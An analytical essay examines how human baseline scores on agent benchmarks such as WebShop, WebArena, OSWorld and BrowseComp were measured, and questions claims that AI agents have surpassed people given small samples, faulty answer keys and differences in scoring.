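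Results for the same method can differ by more than that. LATS, which explores a tree of possible actions before choosing, scored 66.1 in the comparison by Potamitis and colleagues and 75.9 in *A Training-free LLM Framework with Interaction between Contextually Related Subtasks* (2025), also with GPT-3.5. The 2025 paper's new method had a task score of 76.4, just above the 75.5 of WebShop's "average human", and a success rate of 48%, just below the human's 50.0%.

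### Later agents

Success rates rose much further once researchers trained small models on WebShop itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 37% to over 85%. Du, Liu and colleagues reached 82.6% with a model of the same size in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026). They first trained it to finish tasks from near the end, then moved the starting point earlier. The model in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reached 85.16%, with a task score of 92.92.

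These success rates are far above the experts' 59.6% and the best worker's 69.5%, but they don't show that the agents are better shoppers than people. Like the result of Yu and colleagues, the 85.16% comes from the catalogue of only 1,000 products. It is also an average over three training runs, each tested on 128 episodes. For each run, the researchers chose whichever of the last three saved versions of the model had the highest validation success rate, which probably raises the result slightly.

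The interface also affects scores. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) used a "text-rich" version of WebShop that tends to produce better results. Published success rates for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, show the effect. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's success rate is 56.8% in Du and colleagues' table and 71.35% in the paper with the 85.16% result, which uses the text-rich version. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates are 66.1% and 75.0%. Other settings may also have differed, but these gaps of 9 to 15 points are large compared with the differences between competing methods.

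The model that reached 85.16% also had much more practice than the workers. It trained for 150 rounds of 128 episodes each, or 19,200 episodes in total, while a WebShop worker had five trial tasks, a written guide and perhaps 80 further episodes. General-purpose models without such training do much worse. Du and colleagues list GPT-4o at 23.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35.9%, although both models are now old.

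Methods that leave the model unchanged fall in between. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini a growing library of lessons from earlier episodes. On 100 tasks, its success rate rose from 30% to a peak of 42%, while a method that retries failed tasks reached 45%. The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) automatically rewrites the prompts, tools and control rules around a model, and raised one agent's success rate from 60% to a peak of 76%. These peaks are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several rounds.

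Small test sets are common. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses 128 tasks and *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) uses 200. The second paper also limits each episode to ten turns, fewer than WebShop's experts took on average.

Some agents make the same mistake as the impatient workers. In the original paper, reinforcement learning roughly halved the length of the best model's episodes. The model explored fewer products and chose the right options less often, and its success rate barely changed. In *HarnessX*, 46% of failures were purchases of the wrong product, including cases where the agent settled on a weak match before comparing others. But short episodes can also be efficient. The model that improved from 37% to over 85% went from more than seven actions per episode to about four. Stopping early does little harm if the first product found is usually right, which is much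 more likely in a catalogue of 1,000 products than in one of 1.18 million.

Other agents fail by not stopping. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 256 of the 568 failed episodes reached the 15-action limit. An agent in the study by Zhu and colleagues used up its steps trying to buy a product from a page where the button didn't work, instead of going back to the main product page. The failures in Yu's test were concentrated on certain tasks. The agent tried each of 500 tasks six times and never solved 63 of them, which account for two thirds of its failed episodes. The workers who bought the lamp and the candle had barely started looking, whereas a longer search would not necessarily have helped the agent with those 63 tasks.

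## Repeated measurements of people on WebArena tasks

WebShop's human scores all come from one small pool of workers, and a different pool might have scored quite differently. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, allows a partial check of how much human scores vary, because three research teams have had people attempt its tasks. The human success rates range from 78% to 93%. On the related benchmark VisualWebArena, two teams got results between 73% and 89%.

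*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes an online store, the administration pages of another store, a discussion forum modeled on Reddit and a copy of the software development site GitLab, along with tools such as a map and an offline Wikipedia. Some tasks are questions, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others require finding a certain page or changing a site, for example by deleting a scammer's reviews. A program grades each task without partial credit, either by comparing the answer with an answer key or by checking the state of the site. A few tasks are impossible, and the correct response to these is "N/A".

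The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks to fill in. Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" means copying one software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" means repeating the same steps for many.

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same store and forum and adds a classified ads site. All 910 of its tasks require looking at pictures. One task is to find something like the shirt a man is wearing in a photo and add it to a wish list.

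### Two groups of students, ten points apart

For the original human baseline, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. They succeeded on 74.68% of information-seeking tasks (59 of 79) and 81.32% of the others (74 of 91). The gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

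Zhou and colleagues reviewed the recordings of the 37 failures. In half of them, the student misread the request (giving a travel distance instead of a travel time), gave an incomplete answer (a name without the email address) or left the task unfinished (filling in only some of a product's details). The other failures were more serious, because the student's actions were entirely off target. WebArena gives someone who finds the right customer but omits the email address the same zero as someone who never finds the customer, whereas a comparable mistake in WebShop would earn partial credit.

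The students recognized every impossible task in their sample (seven, judging by the published percentages). GPT-4 had largely the same instructions, including the advice to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible, and it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that one sentence of advice raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. The students always had the advice, so its effect on people is unknown.

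Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, had people attempt 100 WebArena tasks for comparison with their own desktop tasks. The participants were college students majoring in computer science, who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They succeeded in 88% of the tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. (The graduate students' 110 seconds is a mean, which a few very long episodes can pull up, so the second group was not necessarily three times as fast.)

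If the two groups were equally good and every attempt were independent, a ten-point gap would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But attempts by the same person are not independent, and one weak performer in a group of five can lower the group's success rate a lot. If the graduate students shared the tasks equally, and four of them succeeded in 85% of theirs and the fifth in 50%, the overall rate would be 78%. Zhou and colleagues give no individual results, so this remains possible.

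Familiarity with the software and technical background can't explain the gap, because the group that was new to the software scored higher and both groups studied computer science. Zhou and colleagues warn that other people might get different results. Many of the tasks require specialized knowledge, and an average user may not know what a merge request is (a proposal to add changes to a software project). Neither study tested average users, so both figures are probably too high for the general public.

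The choice of tasks may account for part of the gap. The original study counted every template once. Xie and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 100 tasks, and if they drew them at random from all 812, templates with many tasks had more weight. Even two samples with the same templates could differ in difficulty, since one might include a template's task about a single software project and the other its task about all of Facebook's projects.

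### Familiarity and tutorials

Seven college students provided the human baseline for VisualWebArena. Several had helped create the tasks, but none attempted tasks they had created. They succeeded in 88.7% of 230 tasks, each from a different template. Their success rates on the three sites ranged from 87.1% on the forum to 91.1% on the classified ads, a difference that chance could easily produce.

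Most of the students' mistakes were small, such as putting an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. On tasks that required an exhaustive search, such as finding the post that contained one exact image, they often gave up after five to ten minutes and assumed that the task was impossible. This was understandable, because 46 of the benchmark's 910 tasks are impossible, and someone who has searched for ten minutes can't easily tell a well-hidden post from a missing one. In many shopping tasks that asked for the cheapest or best-reviewed product, the students also settled on a product before checking every candidate page. Koh and colleagues expected strong agents to do well on these exhaustive-search tasks and perhaps to outperform people.

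Jang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the only direct test of how much preparation matters, in *VideoWebArena*. They recorded 74 video tutorials that show how to do WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks. For each tutorial they picked one task, and two people attempted it, one with the tutorial and one without. On WebArena tasks, the success rate was 93.1% with a tutorial and 82.6% without. On VisualWebArena tasks, it was 88.6% with a tutorial and 72.7% without. People with a tutorial also needed fewer steps, 6.1 instead of 12.0 on WebArena and 8.2 instead of 12.4 on VisualWebArena.

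| Team | People | WebArena tasks | VisualWebArena tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Five computer science graduate students | 78.24% | |
| Xie and colleagues | Computer science college students new to the software | 88% | |
| Koh and colleagues | Seven college students, some of them task creators | | 88.7% |
| Jang and colleagues, no tutorial | Authors of the paper | 82.6% | 72.7% |
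| Jang and colleagues, with tutorial | Authors of the paper | 93.1% | 88.6% |

The samples behind the tutorial results are small. The VisualWebArena percentages are consistent with 39 and 32 successes in 44 tasks, which leaves about 30 WebArena tasks. The gap on WebArena is roughly three tasks. The two WebArena percentages can't both come from the same number of tasks, so a few attempts may be missing. Across both benchmarks, the difference is a little over two standard errors. A tutorial probably helps, but its effect could be anywhere from a few percentage points to about 25.

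The design also mixes the tutorial's effect with differences between people, because the attempts with and without the tutorial were always made by different people. The baseliners were three of the paper's authors. None of them attempted a task from their own tutorial, but they had built a benchmark on these sites and presumably knew them well, so the benefit for a real beginner could be larger.

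Video tutorials did not improve GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena tasks, which was 14.9% without them, 13.8% with a written summary of the video and 9.9% with still frames from it. Giving the tutorial to both people and the model would therefore widen people's lead, at least over GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Jang and colleagues also tested people on 111 tasks that depend on a fact shown in a video, such as buying a product that appears in it. People found the right fact in 79.3% of these tasks and completed 73.9%, so at least six failures came after the person had found the fact. The team attributes many failures in both sets of tasks to carelessness or misinterpretation, similar to the milder half of the graduate students' failures.

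A small study gives some idea of the effect of familiarity. In *Unveiling Disparities in Web Task Handling Between Human and Web Agent*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked four people to think aloud during two tasks modeled on VisualWebArena but done on the live Amazon and Reddit sites. The tasks were to find the cheapest capsules of a particular Lavazza coffee and to find a certain user's popular post from ten months earlier. Two participants knew the sites and this kind of task, and two did not.

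The familiar participants relied on what they already knew, while the others had to explore to find out what the task meant and what the site could do. Even people who knew Amazon well had to do some exploring, such as looking up the different types of Lavazza coffee before they could choose. When an approach failed, participants usually went back to an earlier point in their plan instead of starting over. They also often planned a separate step to check something they had just found.

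This fits the tutorial results, since people have little need to explore and backtrack after a video has shown them where everything is. It also suggests why familiarity doesn't prevent every error. Of the 156 remarks and actions that Son and colleagues classified, 41 were discoveries about the task or the site, and only 6 were checks of the task's conditions. Rereading the request is the obvious way to avoid giving a distance instead of a time, but people who know the site don't necessarily do it. The counts are only a rough guide, because people don't voice everything they think, and the study reports no success rates for the two pairs.

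Familiarity can't explain all of the differences in the table either. Two groups with inside knowledge of VisualWebArena, both without tutorials, scored 88.7% and 72.7%. The second figure comes from only 44 tasks, so some of the gap may be luck. The rest could come from the choice of tasks or from the people, and the published results don't separate the two.

### Faulty answer keys

Some of the students' recorded failures may have been errors in the benchmark. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious tasks on the same sites, includes a review of 229 WebArena tasks that found problems in 134. In 75 cases the annotation was wrong or the instruction ambiguous, and in 59 the scoring was faulty. For example, a GPT model that judges some of the answers could reject one for its format even though no format was specified.

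Even if all the tasks outside the review were sound, the 134 faulty ones would make up 16.5% of the 812 tasks. At that rate, about 28 of the graduate students' 170 tasks would be faulty, and the students failed 37. Not every fault turns a correct attempt into a failure, and some let a wrong attempt pass. Still, Zhou and colleagues attribute all of the failures to the students, and where an instruction was ambiguous, a student who "misread" it may have interpreted it reasonably but differently from the answer key. If every failure in the milder half had counted as a success, the students' success rate would have been about 89%, almost the same as the second group's 88%. That is too generous, because leaving out a requested email address is plainly a mistake, but it shows how much the success rate depends on the scoring.

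The three WebArena studies may not have scored people in the same way. In the tutorial study, another author checked each attempt, and a person can accept a correct answer in an unexpected format. Xie and colleagues write that they used "the same evaluation setup" for the WebArena tasks as for their own, which could mean WebArena's scoring programs or a person's judgment. If people judged the attempts, the difference in scoring could explain much of the ten-point gap. Scoring and the possibility of one weak student among five seem a better explanation together than any difference in skill between the two groups.

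Changes left on the sites by earlier tasks could also have affected the results. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 300 tasks on 20 web applications, points out that WebArena keeps changes from one task to the next. If one participant deletes some reviews and the next has to count the reviews, a correct count may not match the answer key. Zhou and colleagues provide a way to reset the sites, but the descriptions of the human studies don't mention whether anyone used it between tasks.

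### Agents on the corrected tasks

*WebArena Verified* presents a corrected version of the benchmark, made by auditing all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and repairing the scoring. For one agent, the corrected version marked about 11% fewer correct runs as failures. According to ServiceNow's project page, *WebArena-Verified*, a language model no longer judges any of the answers.

The best agents score about four points below the original human score of 78.24%, both on these corrected tasks and on the original ones. On the corrected tasks, *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports a success rate of 67.3% for that model. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) reports 73.9% for NorthCUA-Pro, a model trained to operate computers, which was the highest score in a comparison that included published results for other systems and new tests of six general-purpose models. On the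 original tasks, the highest score on a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev is 74.3%, from February 2026.

The original human figure doesn't really apply to the corrected tasks. Clearer instructions remove one cause of misreading, and better scoring accepts more correct answers, so the same students would probably have scored higher. Some attempts could also lose credit, since the new version checks more strictly whether a requested change took place. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* mentions no new test of people. The second group of students scored 88% and authors without tutorials scored 82.6%, so a success rate in the 80s seems likely for people with a technical background. The best agent would then trail them by closer to ten points than four, and an agent that reached 79% would still be behind.

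The human and agent scores are also averaged differently. The students did one task per template, while NorthCUA-Pro's 73.9% covers all 812 tasks, so templates with many tasks count more in its score. *WebArena Verified* also reports averages that weight every template equally, which would match the human study better. Scores also depend on the mix of sites. NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of single-site tasks but only 17 of the 48 multi-site tasks. *Web$hell* (2026), another agent study, left out 23 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they needed was no longer available, and omitting that many can shift a score by up to about three points.

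For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people reviewed agents' runs on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. Common problems in 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5 included premature answers, unfinished exploration and incomplete workflows, which resemble the students' incomplete answers and half-finished forms. Other problems, such as endless scrolling and actions in an invalid format, are hard to imagine in a person using an ordinary browser. Each run in the audit's main comparison was limited to 25 steps, so some of the unfinished exploration may be due to the limit rather than the agent stopping on its own.

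Testing people on the corrected tasks would take little time. The 170 attempts behind the original 78.24% success rate took about five hours in total, at 110 seconds per task.

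## OSWorld's human score and the claim that models surpassed it

The best agents now score above the human baseline on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, though they are still a few points below the original human score on WebArena. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had surpassed human performance on OSWorld, and newer models score about ten points higher than GPT-5.4. These OSWorld comparisons all use a human score from one study of computer science students, published in 2024.

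### The students behind the figure

In OSWorld, a person or agent carries out a task on a virtual Ubuntu Linux computer, such as erasing all the highlighting in a document. The 369 tasks involve Chrome, the LibreOffice office programs, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code and a few others, and 101 tasks need more than one program. A script then checks the final state of the machine, for example the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Thirty tasks are impossible because they require features the software doesn't have, and the correct response is to declare them infeasible.

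People completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds, although many tasks took 15 minutes or more. As in their WebArena comparison, Xie and colleagues tested computer science students, whom they describe as new to both the tasks and the software. "New to the software" probably refers to programs such as GIMP and LibreOffice, since nearly all computer science students have used Chrome.

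Xie and colleagues don't state how many students took part or how many attempted each task, but the published percentages strongly suggest the second number. The table converts these percentages into counts.

| Group of tasks | Tasks (calculated) | Successes (calculated) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% |
| Office programs | 117 | 84 | 71.79% |
| Chrome, VLC (media player), Thunderbird (email) | 78 | 55 | 70.51% |
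| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 36 | 73.47% |
| Several programs | 101 | 74 | 73.27% |
| **All tasks** | **369** | **267** | **72.36%** |
| Took people up to 1 minute | 106 | 90 | 84.91% |
| Took people 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 120 | 81.08% |
| Took people over 3 minutes | 115 | 57 | 49.57% |

Both ways of dividing the tasks give whole numbers of successes that add up to 267 out of 369. One scored result per task would produce these whole numbers, so most likely a single student attempted each task once.

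Of the 102 failures, 58 were on the slowest 115 tasks and only 16 on tasks that took a minute or less. The link between slowness and failure is partly circular, since someone who is stuck takes longer. Still, most of these failures can't be explained by the kind of impatience seen in WebShop's weaker workers, who bought something after four clicks.

Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark in detail, suspects that many of the long times come from people learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. This is plausible, although the students did about as well with GIMP and VS Code as with Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird. The two sets of tasks are too small and too different to rule out an effect of familiarity.

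The students' errors are otherwise poorly documented. Xie and colleagues mention that people often make careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and editing spreadsheets in bulk. They also found that people struggle with some tasks that a short command can solve, such as recording processor activity for 30 seconds. Epoch AI assumes that the causes of the failures include ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks.

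For example, one instruction is to align a textbox on a slide to the right. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this clearly means the text inside the box or could also mean the box itself. Epoch AI infers from the human score that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. But students could have guessed the intended meaning of some ambiguous instructions, so 28% is only an upper limit on the share of tasks they failed because of ambiguity. The share of ambiguous tasks could be higher.

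### How the score became a threshold

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months dealing with more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed, instructions were unclear, and some scripts rejected valid solutions. In one task, the user wants the first two paragraphs double-spaced, and the team had to change the script to accept either spacing for the empty line between them.

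The team re-ran the agents on the corrected tasks, but its announcement does not mention retesting people. The team kept a human estimate of "~72% from our original study" and calculated that the best agent, at 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability. This calculation divides the agent's score on the corrected tasks by the human score on the uncorrected ones.

Later claims make the same comparison. An online essay, *The Machine That Learned to Click*, says that an agent from the company Simular "passed the human" with 72.6%, a lead of 0.24 points, or less than one task. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%", and cited the original paper for the human figure in a footnote. The project page by Xie and colleagues still gives 72.36%. None of these sources mentions a new test of people, so the human score on the corrected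 tasks appears to be unknown.

The students would probably have done better on the corrected version, because its instructions are clearer and its scripts more tolerant. Repairs to tasks whose websites had changed since 2024 would have made little difference, since the students presumably used the sites while they still worked. They would have matched GPT-5.4 by completing ten of the 102 tasks they failed.

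It is hard to judge how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scoring scripts and adjusted instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions and that another 10% changed in the following months. Even the 72.36% human score may not come from one fixed set of tasks, since Xie and colleagues kept repairing tasks while testing people.

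The scoring may also differ slightly between people and models. OSWorld's scripts can award a fraction of a point for a partly finished task. The students' results are whole numbers in every group, so their attempts probably counted only as right or wrong. The rules let testers leave out eight Google Drive tasks, which reduces the total from 369 to 361. OpenAI's 75.0% does not match a whole number of successes out of either total, so it either includes partial credit or averages several runs.

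Technical settings can change a model's score by more than GPT-5.4's lead over the students. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, then raised this to 74.0% after adding a setting that preserves the full resolution of the screenshots. This seems fair, since people also see the full screen, but it raised the score by 9.3 points, more than three times GPT-5.4's lead, and put the earlier model above the students' 72.4%.

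### What a lead of 2.6 points can show

Even if the two versions of the tasks were equally difficult, GPT-5.4's lead would be too small to settle much. If the 369 human results and 361 model results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7236 \cdot 0.2764}{369} + \frac{0.750 \cdot 0.250}{361}} \approx 0.033$$

or about 3.3 points. The lead of 2.6 points is less than one standard error. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 4 points in the students' favor to 9 points in the model's favor.

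The samples are not really independent, because the students and the model attempted mostly the same tasks. If both tend to fail on the same tasks, the comparison is more precise than the formula suggests. What matters then is the number of tasks on which one succeeded and the other failed. With a lead of ten tasks, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance requires no more than 26 such disagreements:

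$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{d}} \geq 1.96 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \leq 26$$

The students and the model would have to get the same result on at least 93% of the tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 143 tasks. The true number is probably between 26 and 143, but 26 seems too low because Xie and colleagues found clear differences between what people and agents find difficult, although the agents they studied were much weaker. Anyone with task-by-task results for both could count the disagreements directly.

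The human score also depends on which students took part, and one person's errors tend to cluster. The formula accounts for neither, so it probably understates the human score's uncertainty.

### Scores above 85%

These objections are much weaker against later models. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) puts the best scores on OSWorld-Verified above 85% as of July 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official rankings, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, both dated August 1, 2026. Each score comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps per task.

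A score of 86.0% is 13.6 points above the students' score, or more than four standard errors by the same calculation. The corrections to the benchmark are unlikely to account for this gap, because they would have to turn about 50 of the students' 102 failures into successes, compared with ten for GPT-5.4.

We can therefore fairly conclude that the best models outperform people like these students on OSWorld's tasks. The students were computer science majors, who probably handle an unfamiliar program better than most people.

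But the same score is a poor measure of how skilled users would perform. A bookkeeper who works in spreadsheets every day would probably fail fewer of the spreadsheet tasks than a student seeing LibreOffice for the first time. The models had much more preparation than the students. XLANG Lab attributes the success of the leading models in 2025 mainly to training on large collections of recorded human computer use. The human study did not include a separate group of skilled users, who would be a closer match for such models than beginners are.

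The faulty tasks limit how far skilled users could outscore models on OSWorld. Epoch AI's review found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after the corrections. If correct attempts failed on all of these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90%. Some of the errors let wrong attempts pass, so the real limit is less clear. But a model that scores 86% may already be close to that limit, which would leave skilled users little room to show an advantage.

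The models also don't necessarily work the way people do. Epoch AI estimates that a terminal alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks, and that commands and short Python programs can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. For instance, a model can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with a script. The scoring doesn't penalize this, and it makes no difference to someone who just wants the spreadsheet filled in. But a high score then reflects programming skill as well as the ability to operate windows and menus.

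A newer benchmark, *OS-Omni* (November 2026), supports the claim for Linux but not for computers in general. *OS-Omni* tested people who had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before. The table compares them with the best of nine models on each operating system, with 48 tasks per system.

| System | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% |
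| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% |

The human score on Linux is close to the 72.36% from 2024, although the tasks are different and generally longer. Three models scored above it, at 85.4%, 89.6% and 95.8%. At least in this comparison, the frontier models did much better on Linux than on Windows or macOS. This contrasts with Epoch AI's suspicion that OSWorld might understate what models can do because developers would focus on more popular systems than Linux.

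### The longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0

With scores on the original tasks this high, XLANG Lab released a successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. The original times came from students who were new to the software, so the ratio probably understates how much more work the new tasks involve.

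One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives partway through. It also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it. A program simulates the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

In this benchmark, two annotators independently complete each task from start to finish and check that the instruction is solvable and the scoring sensible. If they disagree, the team revises the task or its scoring, and it removes tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible, but it can't provide a fair human success rate because the annotators' attempts help decide which tasks stay and what counts as correct.

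The paper's main results and its description of the benchmark give human times but no human success rate, so there is no new figure to replace the 72.36% and no threshold for saying that a model has surpassed people. Two of the original OSWorld's creators attempted each task as a similar check, but Xie and colleagues also tested outsiders.

Even skilled outsiders could have a success rate well below 100%. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and full completion requires passing all of them. Someone who passes each checkpoint 98% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 58% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows why a model's completion rate is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with.

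The best agent in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit for individual checkpoints. GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13%. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5%, more than ten points above the students' score.

The agents mostly managed individual clicks and commands, but failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final checks. They spent less than 7% of their steps and other effort on finding and fixing their mistakes. Some human failures on WebArena were similar, but those tasks took minutes rather than hours.

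### Repetitive work and the number of steps

*OS-Marathon* includes a human success rate on long tasks. Each of its 100 tasks requires repeating one procedure many times, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report, and typically takes 50 to 200 steps. Five people who had not helped create the tasks had a success rate 71 percentage points higher than that of the best agent, GPT-5.4. OpenAI had described the same model's score on OSWorld-Verified as above human performance.

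The gap is much smaller when the scoring gives credit for parts of a task. A field is a single entry, such as the amount on a receipt, and a subtask is everything required for one receipt.

| Unit of scoring | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 88.38% | 68.29% |
| Subtasks | 80.52% | 51.39% |
| Whole tasks | 82.62% | 11.53% |

People's success rate is about two points higher on whole tasks than on subtasks. That should be impossible if a task counts as complete only when every subtask is correct and both averages give each task the same weight. The two figures may weight the tasks differently, or the researchers may have judged people's whole tasks less strictly. If they were less strict with people than with the agent, the 71-point gap is too large. The subtask results are a safer comparison, and people still lead by 29 points there.

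Several agents stopped too soon. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered only two of the five supporting files, then wrote an email with the subject in the wrong field and didn't send it. Other agents took confirmation of one invoice to mean that the whole job was finished. Quitting partway through a list resembles early commitment in WebShop, where agents stop searching for a better product too soon. People got about one field in nine wrong, so repetitive work is not easy for them either.

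*OSWorld-Human* (2025) measures efficiency instead of success. It lists human action sequences for all 369 original tasks, as a reference for how few steps an agent should need. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper's analysis, the median task needs only six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and about 12% of tasks need more than 20. One of the longest, which involves grading multiple-choice exams and recording the scores, needs 104.

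Six actions take far less time than the students' median of 112 seconds, so the students probably spent most of their time reading, looking for the right menu or correcting mistakes. The short sequences show an efficient solution, not how a newcomer typically works. An agent could therefore beat the students' success rate and still take many more steps than necessary. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents average about 30 steps on the original tasks, although a few very long tasks can raise an average more than a median.

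The number of steps matters because agents also spend most of their time between actions. In the agents that *OSWorld-Human* measured, calls to the language model for planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of the total time, and later calls in a task took longer than earlier ones.

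## Long searches in BrowseComp and OfficeQA Pro

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can keep searching the web until it finds an obscure fact that is easy to check. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseComp's questions as ones that people with a web browser can't solve within two hours. This describes their general difficulty and doesn't mean that people solve none of them.

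Lee and colleagues built a similar benchmark from Korean websites. One question asks for the fourth track on an album from 2025. The song's title has five characters, not counting spaces, and its lyrics contain the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times. Someone searching for the song may have to go through hundreds of albums with little sign of whether they are getting closer, but anyone given the title ("Convenience store girl") can confirm it in minutes from the track list and the lyrics.

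### Giving up and time limits

A WebShop worker who stopped early could still earn partial credit for what they had bought, but someone who stops early on a question like the one about the song usually has nothing to submit. The success rate is therefore the share of attempts that end with an answer multiplied by the share of those answers that are correct.

Students also gave up on long searches in VisualWebArena, where some of the tasks really were impossible. When every question has an answer, giving up shows only that the person needed more time than they had or were willing to spend. Suppose that someone has a 10% chance of finding the answer in each half hour of searching. The chance of success after $n$ half hours is

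$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 10% with a 30-minute limit, 34% with two hours and 81% with eight hours. The person's skill is the same in all three cases. Real success rates probably rise more slowly than this, because people solve the easier questions first and then run out of ideas or patience. The times of the successful attempts would help to show how much the limit mattered. If few successes came near the end of the allowed time, a longer limit would probably have added little.

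*VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web research tasks, gave people only 12 minutes per task, roughly as long as the in-depth research agents took. Their five reported completion rates ranged from 1% to 47%. The annotators who produced the answers typically worked for one to two hours per session. Giving people and agents the same time does not equalize the work they can do, since an agent can read a long page in seconds.

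The *VeriWeb* paper assumes, without measuring it, that people with no time limit would score close to 100%, because people wrote all the answers. The annotators had as long as they needed, and reviewers sent unsatisfactory items back for revision. Someone else given only the finished question might fail even with unlimited time.

Researchers can also set rules for giving up. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), seven people attempted 30 web search tasks, with three people per task. They could give up if they saw no clear path to a solution after 30 minutes, or if they had tried for more than an hour. A minimum time stops people from quitting almost immediately and makes failures easier to interpret, although it can't make anyone search seriously.

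### Errors in the answer key

If someone submits an answer that doesn't match the key, the answer may still be correct. A question writer who starts from a known fact can easily confirm that it fits all the clues, but ruling out other answers is much harder. In the Korean example, a second song could meet every condition. Lee and colleagues therefore checked by hand every definite model answer that differed from the key, and kept only questions with a unique answer.

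In *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, graduate researchers answered 40 questions and scored 82.5%. They then worked through the reference solutions and confirmed all 40 official answers, including the seven they had missed, so those misses were probably real mistakes. But following a reference solution is a weak test of whether a question has a second valid answer, because the solution leads directly to the official one.

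### Agents on BrowseComp

Agents now answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4 and 89.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5.2. More recently, the software company Vellum listed 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI blocked websites that contain the benchmark's answers, and used a longer list of blocked sites for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. It also notes that the scores reflect changes in its search system and in the web itself. Such changes also affect any comparison between a model tested now and people tested earlier, since a page that someone needed may have disappeared or become easier to find.

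If most human attempts end without an answer, the human score is unsuitable as an upper reference because it depends heavily on how long people could or would search. A longer limit or better pay might raise it a lot. Every question has an answer that its writer already knew, so the highest achievable score is close to 100%, minus the questions with a wrong answer key or missing evidence. An agent that scores 90% is therefore nearing the limit of the benchmark, whatever the human score was. A low human score can still help estimate how much time an agent saves. If people typically give up after two hours, an agent that finds the answer saves them at least that long.

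Limits affect agents' scores as well. GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on the 300 hand-written questions in *K-BrowseComp*, compared with the 84.4% reported for it on BrowseComp. The Korean setting may explain much of the drop, but the agents were also limited to ten searches per question, the default in the testing software. Some models stopped searching too soon, while others found relevant pages and then lost track of the question's conditions.

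### Finding the page and using it in OfficeQA

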